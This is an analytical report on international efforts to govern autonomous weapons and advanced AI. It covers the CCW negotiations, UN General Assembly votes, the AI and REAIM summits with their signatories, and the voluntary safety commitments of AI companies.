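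The powers also took part by making proposals. In 2023 the United States and several allies submitted draft articles that would have prohibited autonomous weapons incapable of complying with humanitarian law and set out measures for other autonomous weapons. In substance, the American position was fairly close to the two-tier approach, and the disagreement was mostly about whether any of the rules should be legally binding.

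The value of military expertise is harder to isolate. A text on weapons reviews, training and chains of command probably benefits from people with experience of them. The nuclear ban treaty was written without any nuclear-armed state, and its plan for dismantling warheads lacks detail. But France, Britain, South Korea, Australia and Japan could supply much of the same knowledge on autonomous weapons, and all of them reacted favourably to the September draft. The United States and Russia therefore add less expertise than a comparison with the nuclear treaty suggests. They have also refused to accept binding rules, which is the one contribution no other state could make for them.

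Delay is the clearest drawback. In 2014 the discussion was largely about future weapons. By November 2026, according to The Straits Times, armies had used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who think that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. If the experts keep to their timetable, they will finish in 2028, fourteen years after the first meeting. Armies lose more from a ban on a weapon they have already bought, trained with and come to depend on than from a ban on one that is still an idea, so the states that have these weapons gain stronger reasons to refuse as the talks go on.

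Long talks can succeed, as they did with the chemical weapons ban, but in that case Washington and Moscow both came to want a treaty. Both have opposed binding rules in the autonomous weapons talks, and more meetings have not changed their position.

No one can show that an earlier treaty without the military powers would have kept autonomous weapons out of these wars, since the bans on mines and cluster munitions did not restrain Russia in Ukraine. The delay matters most to states that would have accepted limits on themselves and could have had rules in force by now.

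### Defenders and critics

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible (statement reproduced in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The UN's Izumi Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half empty, since Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026. Negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still work.

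A strong argument for the CCW is that its 128 parties include nearly all the states whose conduct matters most for autonomous weapons, and whatever they adopt will have the consent of all of them. A protocol accepted by the United States, Russia and China would have wider coverage than any treaty written elsewhere could. The convention has produced such a rule before. In 1995 its parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and the major powers joined the ban.

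That precedent is thirty years old, and the parties adopted their most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, in 2003. Blinding lasers were also a minor weapon that armies could do without, and nobody now says that of autonomous drones. Belgium, one of the seven sponsors of the one-year plan, warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would badly weaken confidence in the CCW. The parties did not adopt one, though Belgium and the other sponsors joined the consensus on the weaker text.

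The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Halfway through the conference, it had urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The ICRC helped develop the law that Russia considers sufficient, so its view that this law is not enough carries particular weight.

Campaigners were harsher. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were putting the problem off for another two years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told ABC News that governments had settled for a fourteenth year of talk. Some civil society groups called for a process outside the CCW before the conference ended.

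Brazil had co-sponsored the one-year proposal, yet its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued on the last day that states could not "leave the table with empty hands". Without a mandate, the experts' work would have stopped, which Meyer thought would be terrible for the United Nations. Campaigners could answer that an open failure might have served them better, since Canada and Norway each moved negotiations on a weapon out of the CCW after its parties had plainly failed to deal with it. With a mandate in place until the end of 2028, a government that proposes treaty talks elsewhere will be told to wait for Geneva to finish.

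## What has the General Assembly added on autonomous weapons?

Since 2023 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year, always with more than 150 votes in favour and five or fewer against. The resolutions have led to a report by the Secretary-General, two days of talks in New York and an increasingly direct request that the CCW's parties start negotiating. None is legally binding, and their sponsors have not asked the Assembly to call a treaty conference, as the sponsors of the nuclear ban did in 2016.

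### Why Austria opened a second track

After the CCW's parties failed to agree on treaty talks in December 2021, Austria turned to the General Assembly's First Committee. In October 2022 it read a joint statement there on behalf of 70 states, and a year later it sponsored the first resolution on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) attributes the deadlock in the CCW to military powers, which can vote against a resolution in the Assembly but cannot veto it.

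The Assembly also includes governments that have no say in the CCW. The convention has 128 parties, including two, the Holy See and Palestine, that are not UN members. Only 126 of the UN's 193 members are therefore parties, and the 67 outside the convention include Indonesia, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Egypt and Viet Nam, which together have more than 800 million people. Four parties voted against the 2026 resolution, so at least 41 of the 163 governments that voted for it were non-parties.

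Any state may join the CCW, as its defenders can point out. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the CCW's expert group, invited non-parties to attend as observers "or even better, accede" when he briefed delegates in New York in 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands. But observers cannot object to a decision, and Russia began the 2026 review conference by raising a dispute over their rights.

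### Regional conferences and Vienna

Austria and its partners used conferences to build support, as the organisers of the nuclear ban had done. Stop Killer Robots (2023) lists meetings that year in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and the Netherlands. In Costa Rica, Latin American and Caribbean governments jointly called for a binding instrument. The Caribbean Community, most of whose members have not joined the CCW, adopted its own declaration in Trinidad. West African governments met in Sierra Leone in April 2024.

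Later that month Austria hosted the largest of these meetings, in Vienna, with 144 states attending. Its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called it this generation's "Oppenheimer moment". The conference closed with a summary by the Austrian chair that governments could endorse, and there was no text to vote on. Endorsing the summary committed governments to less than the pledge Austria had issued at the 2014 Vienna conference on nuclear weapons.

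### Four resolutions

The Assembly votes on a disarmament resolution twice, first in the First Committee in October or November and then in the full Assembly, usually in December. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, and the states' positions are those they took in the committee.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | A report on governments' views | Talks in New York open to all states | That CCW parties finish their draft elements, with a view to negotiations | That the CCW "advance to negotiations" |
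| First Committee | 164–5–8 | 161–3–13 | 156–5–8 | 163–5–9 |
| Full Assembly | 152–4–11 | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 | Normally votes in December |
| United States | For | For | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Did not vote against |
| India | Against | Abstained | For | Did not vote against |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |
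| Ukraine | Did not vote against | Abstained | Did not vote | Did not vote against |
| Turkey | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Did not vote against |

Committee and plenary totals should be kept separate. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) correctly described the 166 votes in the full Assembly that December as a record, but support in the committee had fallen from 164 to 161 since the previous year. Low attendance explains much of the low plenary total in 2023, when the vote took place on 22 December and ten fewer governments took part than in the committee.

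Support in committee, where the figures cover all four years, has stayed roughly level while the sponsors have asked for more each year, moving from a report to a call for negotiations. Keeping 163 votes for the strongest of the four texts is an achievement.

In the first resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and, as Stop Killer Robots points out, put the subject on its agenda for the following year. António Guterres published his report in the summer of 2024, drawing on 58 submissions from governments, most of which favoured some mix of prohibitions and restrictions. He repeated his call in the report for a binding treaty by 2026. The report recorded the majority's position in a form no state could veto, but it had no effect on the states that opposed a treaty.

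The second resolution mandated the New York talks, which 96 governments attended on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) described them as the first such talks to include all states. First-day speakers included the United States and China, as well as Nigeria, which has signed the CCW but never ratified it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

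The New York talks could also cover human rights, ethics, use by police forces and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The CCW applies only to armed conflict, and its experts work mainly on humanitarian law. A treaty written in the CCW would probably leave out policing, so this wider scope is one of the few substantive arguments for the Assembly that does not depend on the veto.

In 2025 the sponsors returned their focus to the CCW in Geneva, using the third resolution to ask its parties to complete their elements of an instrument. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted on 29 October 2026 for the fourth resolution, which called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The Assembly's majority has so far used its votes chiefly to press the CCW and has not tried to replace it.

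### Why the United States changed sides

The United States supported the first two resolutions under President Biden and opposed the next two under President Trump. The resolutions' wording does not explain the change very well, because by 2025 the sponsors deferred more to the forum Washington prefers, the CCW's expert group. In a statement to the First Committee, the United States (2025) called the group "the best forum" for work on these weapons and said it remained committed to it.

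The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor a yearly resolution on military uses of AI in general, which the United States also supported in 2024 and opposed in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* on that resolution, American diplomats said the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but they welcomed discussion with other countries outside the UN. The same general policy seems the most likely reason for the American vote on autonomous weapons, though the explanation did not mention that vote.

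The committee also voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the official United Nations record. The United States supported seven and opposed four, including two operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly requests or decides something. Russia supported none of the eleven, and China abstained on all of them. American diplomats evidently accepted much of the majority's account of the problem, while Russia's objections went further.

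India moved in the opposite direction, voting against the first resolution, abstaining on the second and supporting the third. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns, but repeated that the CCW was the appropriate forum. The third resolution sends the question back to Geneva, so India's vote for it does not suggest that India would support a treaty conference elsewhere.

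Some of Russia's neighbours have also been hesitant. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in 2024. In 2025 Poland abstained again, Ukraine did not vote, and the other four supported the resolution.

### Does the second track duplicate the first?

Russia has made this objection since the beginning. Its delegate told the committee in November 2023 that the first resolution was aimed at undermining the CCW's expert group, according to the United Nations meeting record. Two years later, Russia complained that the New York talks had amounted to a few states repeating well-known positions, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Ninety-six governments took part, but the complaint about repetition has some force, since delegates at a two-day meeting without a draft can do little except restate their views.

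Separate tracks also require money and time. A small foreign ministry may have one diplomat to cover the CCW, the Assembly's debates, the exchanges on military AI that the Assembly arranged in Geneva for 2026, and the REAIM summits on the same subject. Large ministries can staff all of them. If more tracks are added, the governments that the Assembly was supposed to include may find it hardest to keep up.

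Governments may also use the Assembly to look more committed than they are. A vote for negotiations commits a government to little when starting them would require consensus in another forum. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, 66 of them CCW parties. In October, 163 states voted for negotiations, more than twice as many. Part of the difference may be governments that support a treaty but had not made a formal statement. Even so, the vote probably overstates how many governments would put effort into a treaty.

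Russia weakened its case against additional forums by suggesting in the same speech that states could discuss military AI at no extra cost in the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all members and works by consensus. Belarus made a similar suggestion. Both governments would have accepted an additional forum where they had a veto, so they were not objecting to additional forums as such.

The majority's best reply is that without a credible alternative to the CCW, the military powers can block progress there without consequence. The timing of the first resolution gives this argument some support. The First Committee voted on 1 November 2023, and on 17 November the CCW's parties gave the experts a broader mandate. However, the experts had made real progress earlier that year, so the parties might have agreed to the new mandate anyway.

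The 2026 vote is a less encouraging test. The resolution called for negotiations less than three weeks before the review conference, and the parties then removed the word "negotiate" from the mandate. One reason may be that the sponsors asked the CCW to act without saying what they would do if it refused. Scheduling a treaty conference for 2029 unless the CCW had produced a draft protocol would have put more pressure on Washington and Moscow. It would also have lost votes, probably including India's, and the sponsors seem to have preferred a large majority to a strong threat.

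### What a separate treaty would require

The Assembly could open treaty talks with a resolution that sets a mandate, a place, dates and a budget. Disarmament resolutions normally need only a simple majority. But the UN Charter requires two-thirds of those voting on important questions of peace and security, and opponents could argue that opening these talks was such a question. Under that rule, a proposal with 70 supporters would fail if 36 states voted against it, about as many as opposed the nuclear ban talks in 2016. The sponsors would therefore have to win over many governments that have so far endorsed negotiations only in the CCW.

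If the CCW's experts produced a full draft of a ban on autonomous weapons and one or two powers blocked it, the ban's supporters could also take the draft to the General Assembly, as happened with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. States negotiated that treaty at UN conferences that worked by consensus, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force the following year.

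But the experts do not have a full draft yet. Their text covers definitions, prohibitions and restrictions, and a treaty would also need provisions on entry into force, withdrawal, meetings of the parties and probably some way of checking compliance. The powers also know about the 2013 precedent, so a delegation that expects the majority to take a finished text to New York has a reason to stop the experts from finishing it.

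Governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did on landmines in the Ottawa process. That route needs no Assembly vote, only a country willing to host and pay for the talks, and the organisers can set the voting rules and the conditions for taking part.

It is harder to say who would come. The most obvious candidates are the seven sponsors of the one-year negotiating plan in the CCW and the hosts of the regional conferences. The roughly 70 governments on the campaign's list have said they would negotiate on the experts' text, but this does not commit them to doing so in another forum. Only a few of them are outside the CCW, so the campaign could probably find more support among non-parties. Egypt, which has signed the convention but not ratified it, asked in October 2026 for negotiations with a fixed end date.

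A separate treaty would probably start without most of the countries that make the weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel have voted against even a request to negotiate in the CCW, where each has a veto, so they would almost certainly refuse to join talks where they had none. China and Turkey, which abstained on the first three resolutions, might not join either. France, Britain, Japan, Australia and South Korea might attend, as the Netherlands attended the nuclear ban treaty talks in 2017, but they have so far put their effort into the Geneva text.

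### After the Geneva mandate

Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres, in a video message to the review conference, asked for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The final mandate left those words out. Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty will pass unmet, and his term ends on 31 December.

The outcome makes a separate treaty before 2029 less likely, because the sponsors of the stricter plan accepted the new mandate and would find it hard to start a rival negotiation while the experts are working. Governments that prefer the CCW, including India, can say that the Assembly called for progress and that some has been made.

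The outcome may make a separate treaty more likely after that. If the experts fail again in 2028, the majority can point to fourteen years of talks and a specific Assembly request that the CCW did not meet. Until then, the majority can prepare mainly through the yearly resolution. Its sponsors could ask for a second round of New York talks on subjects the CCW does not cover, or set a date for the Assembly to take over the negotiations. Russia and the United States would vote against either proposal. A vote on the deadline would show how many of the 163 governments want a treaty enough to negotiate one without those two countries.

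## Who attended the AI summits, and who signed?

Twenty-eight countries signed the declaration from the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and 90 have signed the one from the fourth, in New Delhi in 2026. The texts moved from warnings about the most advanced models to a list of voluntary projects. The United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the leading models, have each signed at three of the four summits, but only the first and fourth declarations have both signatures.

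The table lists attendance and signatures separately because a government can sign a summit text without attending, as China more or less did in New Delhi.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Britain | South Korea and Britain | France, with India as co-chair | India |
| Who took part | 28 governments and the EU, by invitation | Much the same invitation list | Participants from over 100 countries | About 118 countries |
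| Level | US vice-president, Chinese vice-minister | Leaders online, ministers in person | US vice-president, Chinese vice-premier | White House science adviser, few or no Chinese officials |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 86 countries and two organisations at first, now 90 and two |
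| United States | Signed | Signed both | Declined | Signed |
| China | Signed | Signed neither | Signed | Signed |
| Britain | Signed | Signed both | Declined | Signed |
| What signatories agreed | To cooperate on identifying the risks of advanced AI | To share testing practices and work on risk thresholds | To pursue shared priorities and back a UN dialogue | To "take note" of voluntary initiatives |

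Press counts often differ from the official ones. The Paris list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 entries, two of which are the European Union and the African Union Commission. Law Gazette counted 60 national governments plus those two bodies. An earlier list, attached to the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had 73 entries, naming Estonia twice and including the AI company Hugging Face and the Paris university Sciences Po.

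### China's half-invitation

Britain kept the first summit small. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) quotes Matt Clifford, one of the summit's planners, who explained that the venue had little room and that the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting. The official attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 27 governments besides the host and does not include Russia.

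China sent its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, to the 2023 Bletchley summit. He spoke at the opening session, and the Chinese delegation asked for developing countries to have a larger role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). China also signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That remains the strongest statement about AI risk that the United States and China have both signed at one of these summits.

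On the second day, Britain held a smaller meeting for senior politicians and left China off the published list of participants. The Japan Times (2023) reports that the Chinese ministry later said Wu had attended, although he appeared in neither the official handshakes nor the group photograph. The ministry referred questions about this to the British organisers. Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* quotes Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, who had already told Bloomberg TV that some sessions were for "like-minded countries".

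The second day produced a more practical agreement. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. It names neither China nor any Chinese company, though Alibaba and Tencent were on the attendance list. Britain thus had China's signature on a general account of the risks but kept the testing among its allies. There was a case for excluding China, since test results can reveal how to misuse a model. But this left one of the two main holders of the technology out of the only part of the summit that dealt directly with what companies do.

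South Korea and Britain repeated the arrangement six months later. They invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Leaders met online on 21 May 2024, and the same ten countries and the EU adopted the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Ministers met in person the next day. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among that day's main participants but not among the governments that adopted the ministers' statement.

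It is unclear why China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) mentions human rights law, but that probably wasn't the obstacle, since the Paris statement that China signed nine months later mentions it too. A more likely obstacle is the signatories' plan to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes. China had no such institute at the time, and the countries that did had left it out of their earlier talks on testing. Brazil and Ireland also signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, although the EU's signature partly covers Ireland.

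### Two refusals in Paris

The ministers in Seoul wanted to draw up proposals on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, in time for the next summit. The Paris statement has no thresholds. Its signatories commended the first two summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and addressed access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. They also reaffirmed their commitment to starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the UN.

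The United States declined to sign the Paris summit's statement and gave no formal reason. President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, and Vice-President JD Vance's speech is the best guide to the new administration's thinking. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, reports that Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, describe the speech as a rebuke to European regulation. Vance had left by the time President Emmanuel Macron gave the closing address, according to DW. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions widespread speculation that the statement's language on diversity and inclusion was part of the reason the United States did not sign.

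In July 2025 a minister, Twycross (2025), wrote to a member of the House of Lords explaining why Britain had not signed. She said the government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to tell what in the declaration the government disagreed with.

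If both governments meant what they said, a single draft could hardly have satisfied them, because Britain found the Paris text too weak and the United States found the whole approach too restrictive. But Britain's explanation became harder to accept a year later, when it signed the New Delhi declaration, which has no section on global governance and only a few general phrases on security. In both years Britain did what the United States did. It may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington in Paris, or it may have decided by 2026 that refusing a host's declaration was not worth the trouble.

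RUSI adds that several other countries involved in the Bletchley process refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed at Bletchley but are missing from the Paris list. A missing name does not show whether a government refused, was undecided or sent nobody able to sign.

### The New Delhi declaration

India's summit was much larger than the others. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American research institute IAPS, reports delegates from over 100 countries and more than 20 heads of state. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reports about 118 participating countries. Neither the United States nor China sent its leader. The most senior American there was Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*.

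The summit took place during the week of the Chinese New Year holiday. TIME describes China as "all but absent", and *Scaling the summit*, in the Indian science magazine Shaastra, reports that China sent no delegation because of the holiday. The date may have been a convenient excuse, since India is a rival of China's, but China endorsed the declaration, which makes a boycott unlikely.

On the Friday, Kratsios said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". The next day India released the declaration, which the United States had endorsed. These positions are compatible because the declaration does not govern anything. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions risk or safety. The signatories mostly take note of or recognise projects, including a charter on access to AI, a collection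 of security tools and a set of principles for retraining workers. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Brookings (2026) reads the American signature as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions.

Governments had settled the wording of the declaration before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated in Brussels on 10 February, is almost word for word the final text, with blanks for the number and names of the countries. Governments that wanted different wording had to ask for it in the weeks before the summit, so attending gave them little chance to change the declaration, and China lost little by staying away.

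Eighty-six countries and two organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration by 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92 entries, including the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran are all on it.

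Some attendees had hoped for more. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute says that people in the corridors discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include them. Companies made separate pledges on data about how people use AI and on testing in under-represented languages.

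### Signatures fell at the military summits

The AI summits do not cover military uses of AI, as the French hosts noted in a footnote to the Paris statement. Governments discuss these uses at a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. REAIM's texts are not binding either.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
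|---|---|---|---|
| Governments endorsing | About 60 | About 60 | 35 of 85 attending |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

At The Hague, governments endorsed a short, general call for responsible use. Seoul's *Blueprint for Action* covered human oversight, risk assessment and compliance with international law in more detail. China opted out, "likely for strategic reasons", according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). India and Israel attended without signing, and the organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The A Coruña text called for somewhat more concrete national measures, such as clear chains of command and sharing information about oversight.

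China had the same leadership in 2023 and 2024, so a change of leadership does not explain its change of position. A more detailed text is one plausible reason, although South Korea's role as host and its alliance with the United States may also have mattered. The American change is harder to interpret because a new president took office between the second and third summits, but it is consistent with the American vote against the UN resolution on military AI a few months earlier.

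### Do signatures grow as commitments soften?

The figures appear to support the claim, since the AI summits gained signatures as their texts became less detailed and the REAIM summits lost signatures as theirs became more detailed. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to endorse the A Coruña text, then endorsed the New Delhi one about two weeks later. A change of administration cannot explain the difference, but it might be because the A Coruña summit dealt with military AI and the New Delhi summit with civilian AI.

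The raw signature totals for the AI summits are misleading because the hosts invited different numbers of governments. Britain invited 27 to Bletchley, so it could not have collected 90 signatures, however undemanding its text. India invited most of the world. The narrower agreements at Bletchley and Seoul had ten countries each partly because the hosts had asked only those ten.

Following the same countries from summit to summit avoids this problem. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 25 signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, 22 signed in Paris and 26 signed in New Delhi. Softer texts did not always attract more support. Ministers in Seoul planned joint work on testing and thresholds and the Paris signatories did not, yet fewer of the Bletchley countries signed in Paris. The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, was among those that did not sign there.

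Whether a country signs seems to depend more on the type of commitment than on the amount. The Paris text required little of the United States, but it included support for a UN dialogue, gender equality and human rights, to which the Trump administration was likely to object. None of these is in the New Delhi declaration, whose signatories instead endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" and respect for national sovereignty. A major power can therefore refuse to sign even a weak text if it is firm on subjects the power dislikes and weak on those it cares about.

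Other explanations are hard to rule out. The two series have held only seven summits between them, each with a different host or theme. The change of administration in Washington came between Seoul and Paris, just as the agenda moved from safety to economic opportunity, so their effects cannot be separated. The United States also had reason not to embarrass India the week of the New Delhi summit. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, on the sidelines, as Nolan reports. Many developing countries may have signed in New Delhi because a developing country was the host and the subject was access to AI.

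The claim is most convincing for China at REAIM and for the United States in 2026. It is much less convincing for Britain, because Britain refused to sign one text on the grounds that it was too vague and then signed a vaguer one. The total number of signatures is also a poor measure of success for a voluntary text. Judged by coverage, the 28 signatures at Bletchley and the 90 for New Delhi count about equally, because both lists include the United States and China.

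### What outlasted the declarations

The first two summits led to a group of government bodies that test AI models and continue to operate between summits. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley and the United States announced its own. Japan, South Korea and Canada had followed by the Seoul summit, according to CSIS. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU said they wanted to build an international network of these bodies and share information about models' capabilities and risks. The institutes met in San Francisco later that year, according to the Korea Economic Institute.

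The founding members of the network were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. China was not a founding member and has since set up its own counterpart. The members have run joint tests of AI models. Governments have also moved away from the word "safety". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network dropped "safety" from its own name at the end of 2025.

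The other lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Britain commissioned it at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to advise on the first edition. The United States reportedly declined to back the second, while China and Britain supported it.

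China has supported the report but is outside the network, while the United States belongs to the network but has withdrawn its support from the report. The network gives its members practical information about models, and American companies build most of the models worth testing. The report gives the United States little it could not find out for itself, and backing it means endorsing an international body's account of the risks. These explanations are guesses about motive, but they fit what each government has said about AI since 2025.

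Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions the network or the report. The network and the report continued because a few governments paid staff to keep working on them, which did not require 90 signatures every year. Both are modest achievements, because the institutes mostly rely on companies for access to models and no government has to act on the report's findings.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, argued in July 2026 that AI governance must put people at the centre, speaking at the first meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue, also in Geneva. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss government set out the summit's broad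 outline in August. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to The National.

Geneva will be the third AI summit of Trump's second term, so comparing it with Paris and New Delhi will at least hold the American administration constant. A draft that returned to testing or risk thresholds would provide the most useful evidence. If the United States and China both signed it, the idea that only soft texts attract the major powers would look much weaker. Researchers would learn very little from another list of voluntary projects with 90 or more signatories. As in New Delhi, governments will probably settle most of the wording before delegates arrive, so the drafts that circulate in spring 2027 will deserve more attention than the list of attendees.

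## Does it matter which AI companies take part?

Which AI companies take part matters a great deal for voluntary pledges, because a company that refuses to sign has no obligations under them, but it matters much less when a law backs the pledge. Twenty companies have signed the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul AI summit, but by December 2025 only twelve had published the kind of safety policy they promised. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models in 2025, but the EU's AI Act still binds it.

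### Why AI companies count as technology holders

Governments own nuclear weapons. Firms such as Lockheed Martin build missiles under contract, but they cannot sell the missiles to the public or decide where to deploy them, so a treaty that binds the government also binds its contractors. AI companies, by contrast, pay for their own research, own the models and sell access to them, often to governments. They also have most of the information a regulator would need, such as test results for dangerous capabilities and records of how customers misuse a model.

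A treaty among states can still bind companies through national law. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare certain industrial plants and admit inspectors, and the firms that run those plants must cooperate even though they had no vote on the treaty. This works only if a government with power over the company has joined. AI rules made without the United States and China would therefore affect most leading developers mainly through the markets where they sell.

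Governments still hold a good deal of power over the companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on models made by the American company Anthropic, and its Fable 5 model briefly went offline worldwide, according to an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. At the G7 summit in Évian that month, President Emmanuel Macron warned in front of President Trump and the chief executives of AI companies that if the United States could switch off models overnight, it would hurt the companies as well as their European customers. The executives could not have settled the matter, because the decision belonged to Washington. A forum on AI therefore needs the home government to permit or enforce a rule, and the company to carry it out.

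### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu of China. MLex (2025) reports that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot AI, which are among China's most important developers, did not sign.

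Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. It would explain how the company tests for severe risks, the thresholds at which it would consider those risks intolerable, and what it would do if a model came close to those thresholds. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. The companies chose their own thresholds, and neither host government could punish a firm that broke its commitments.

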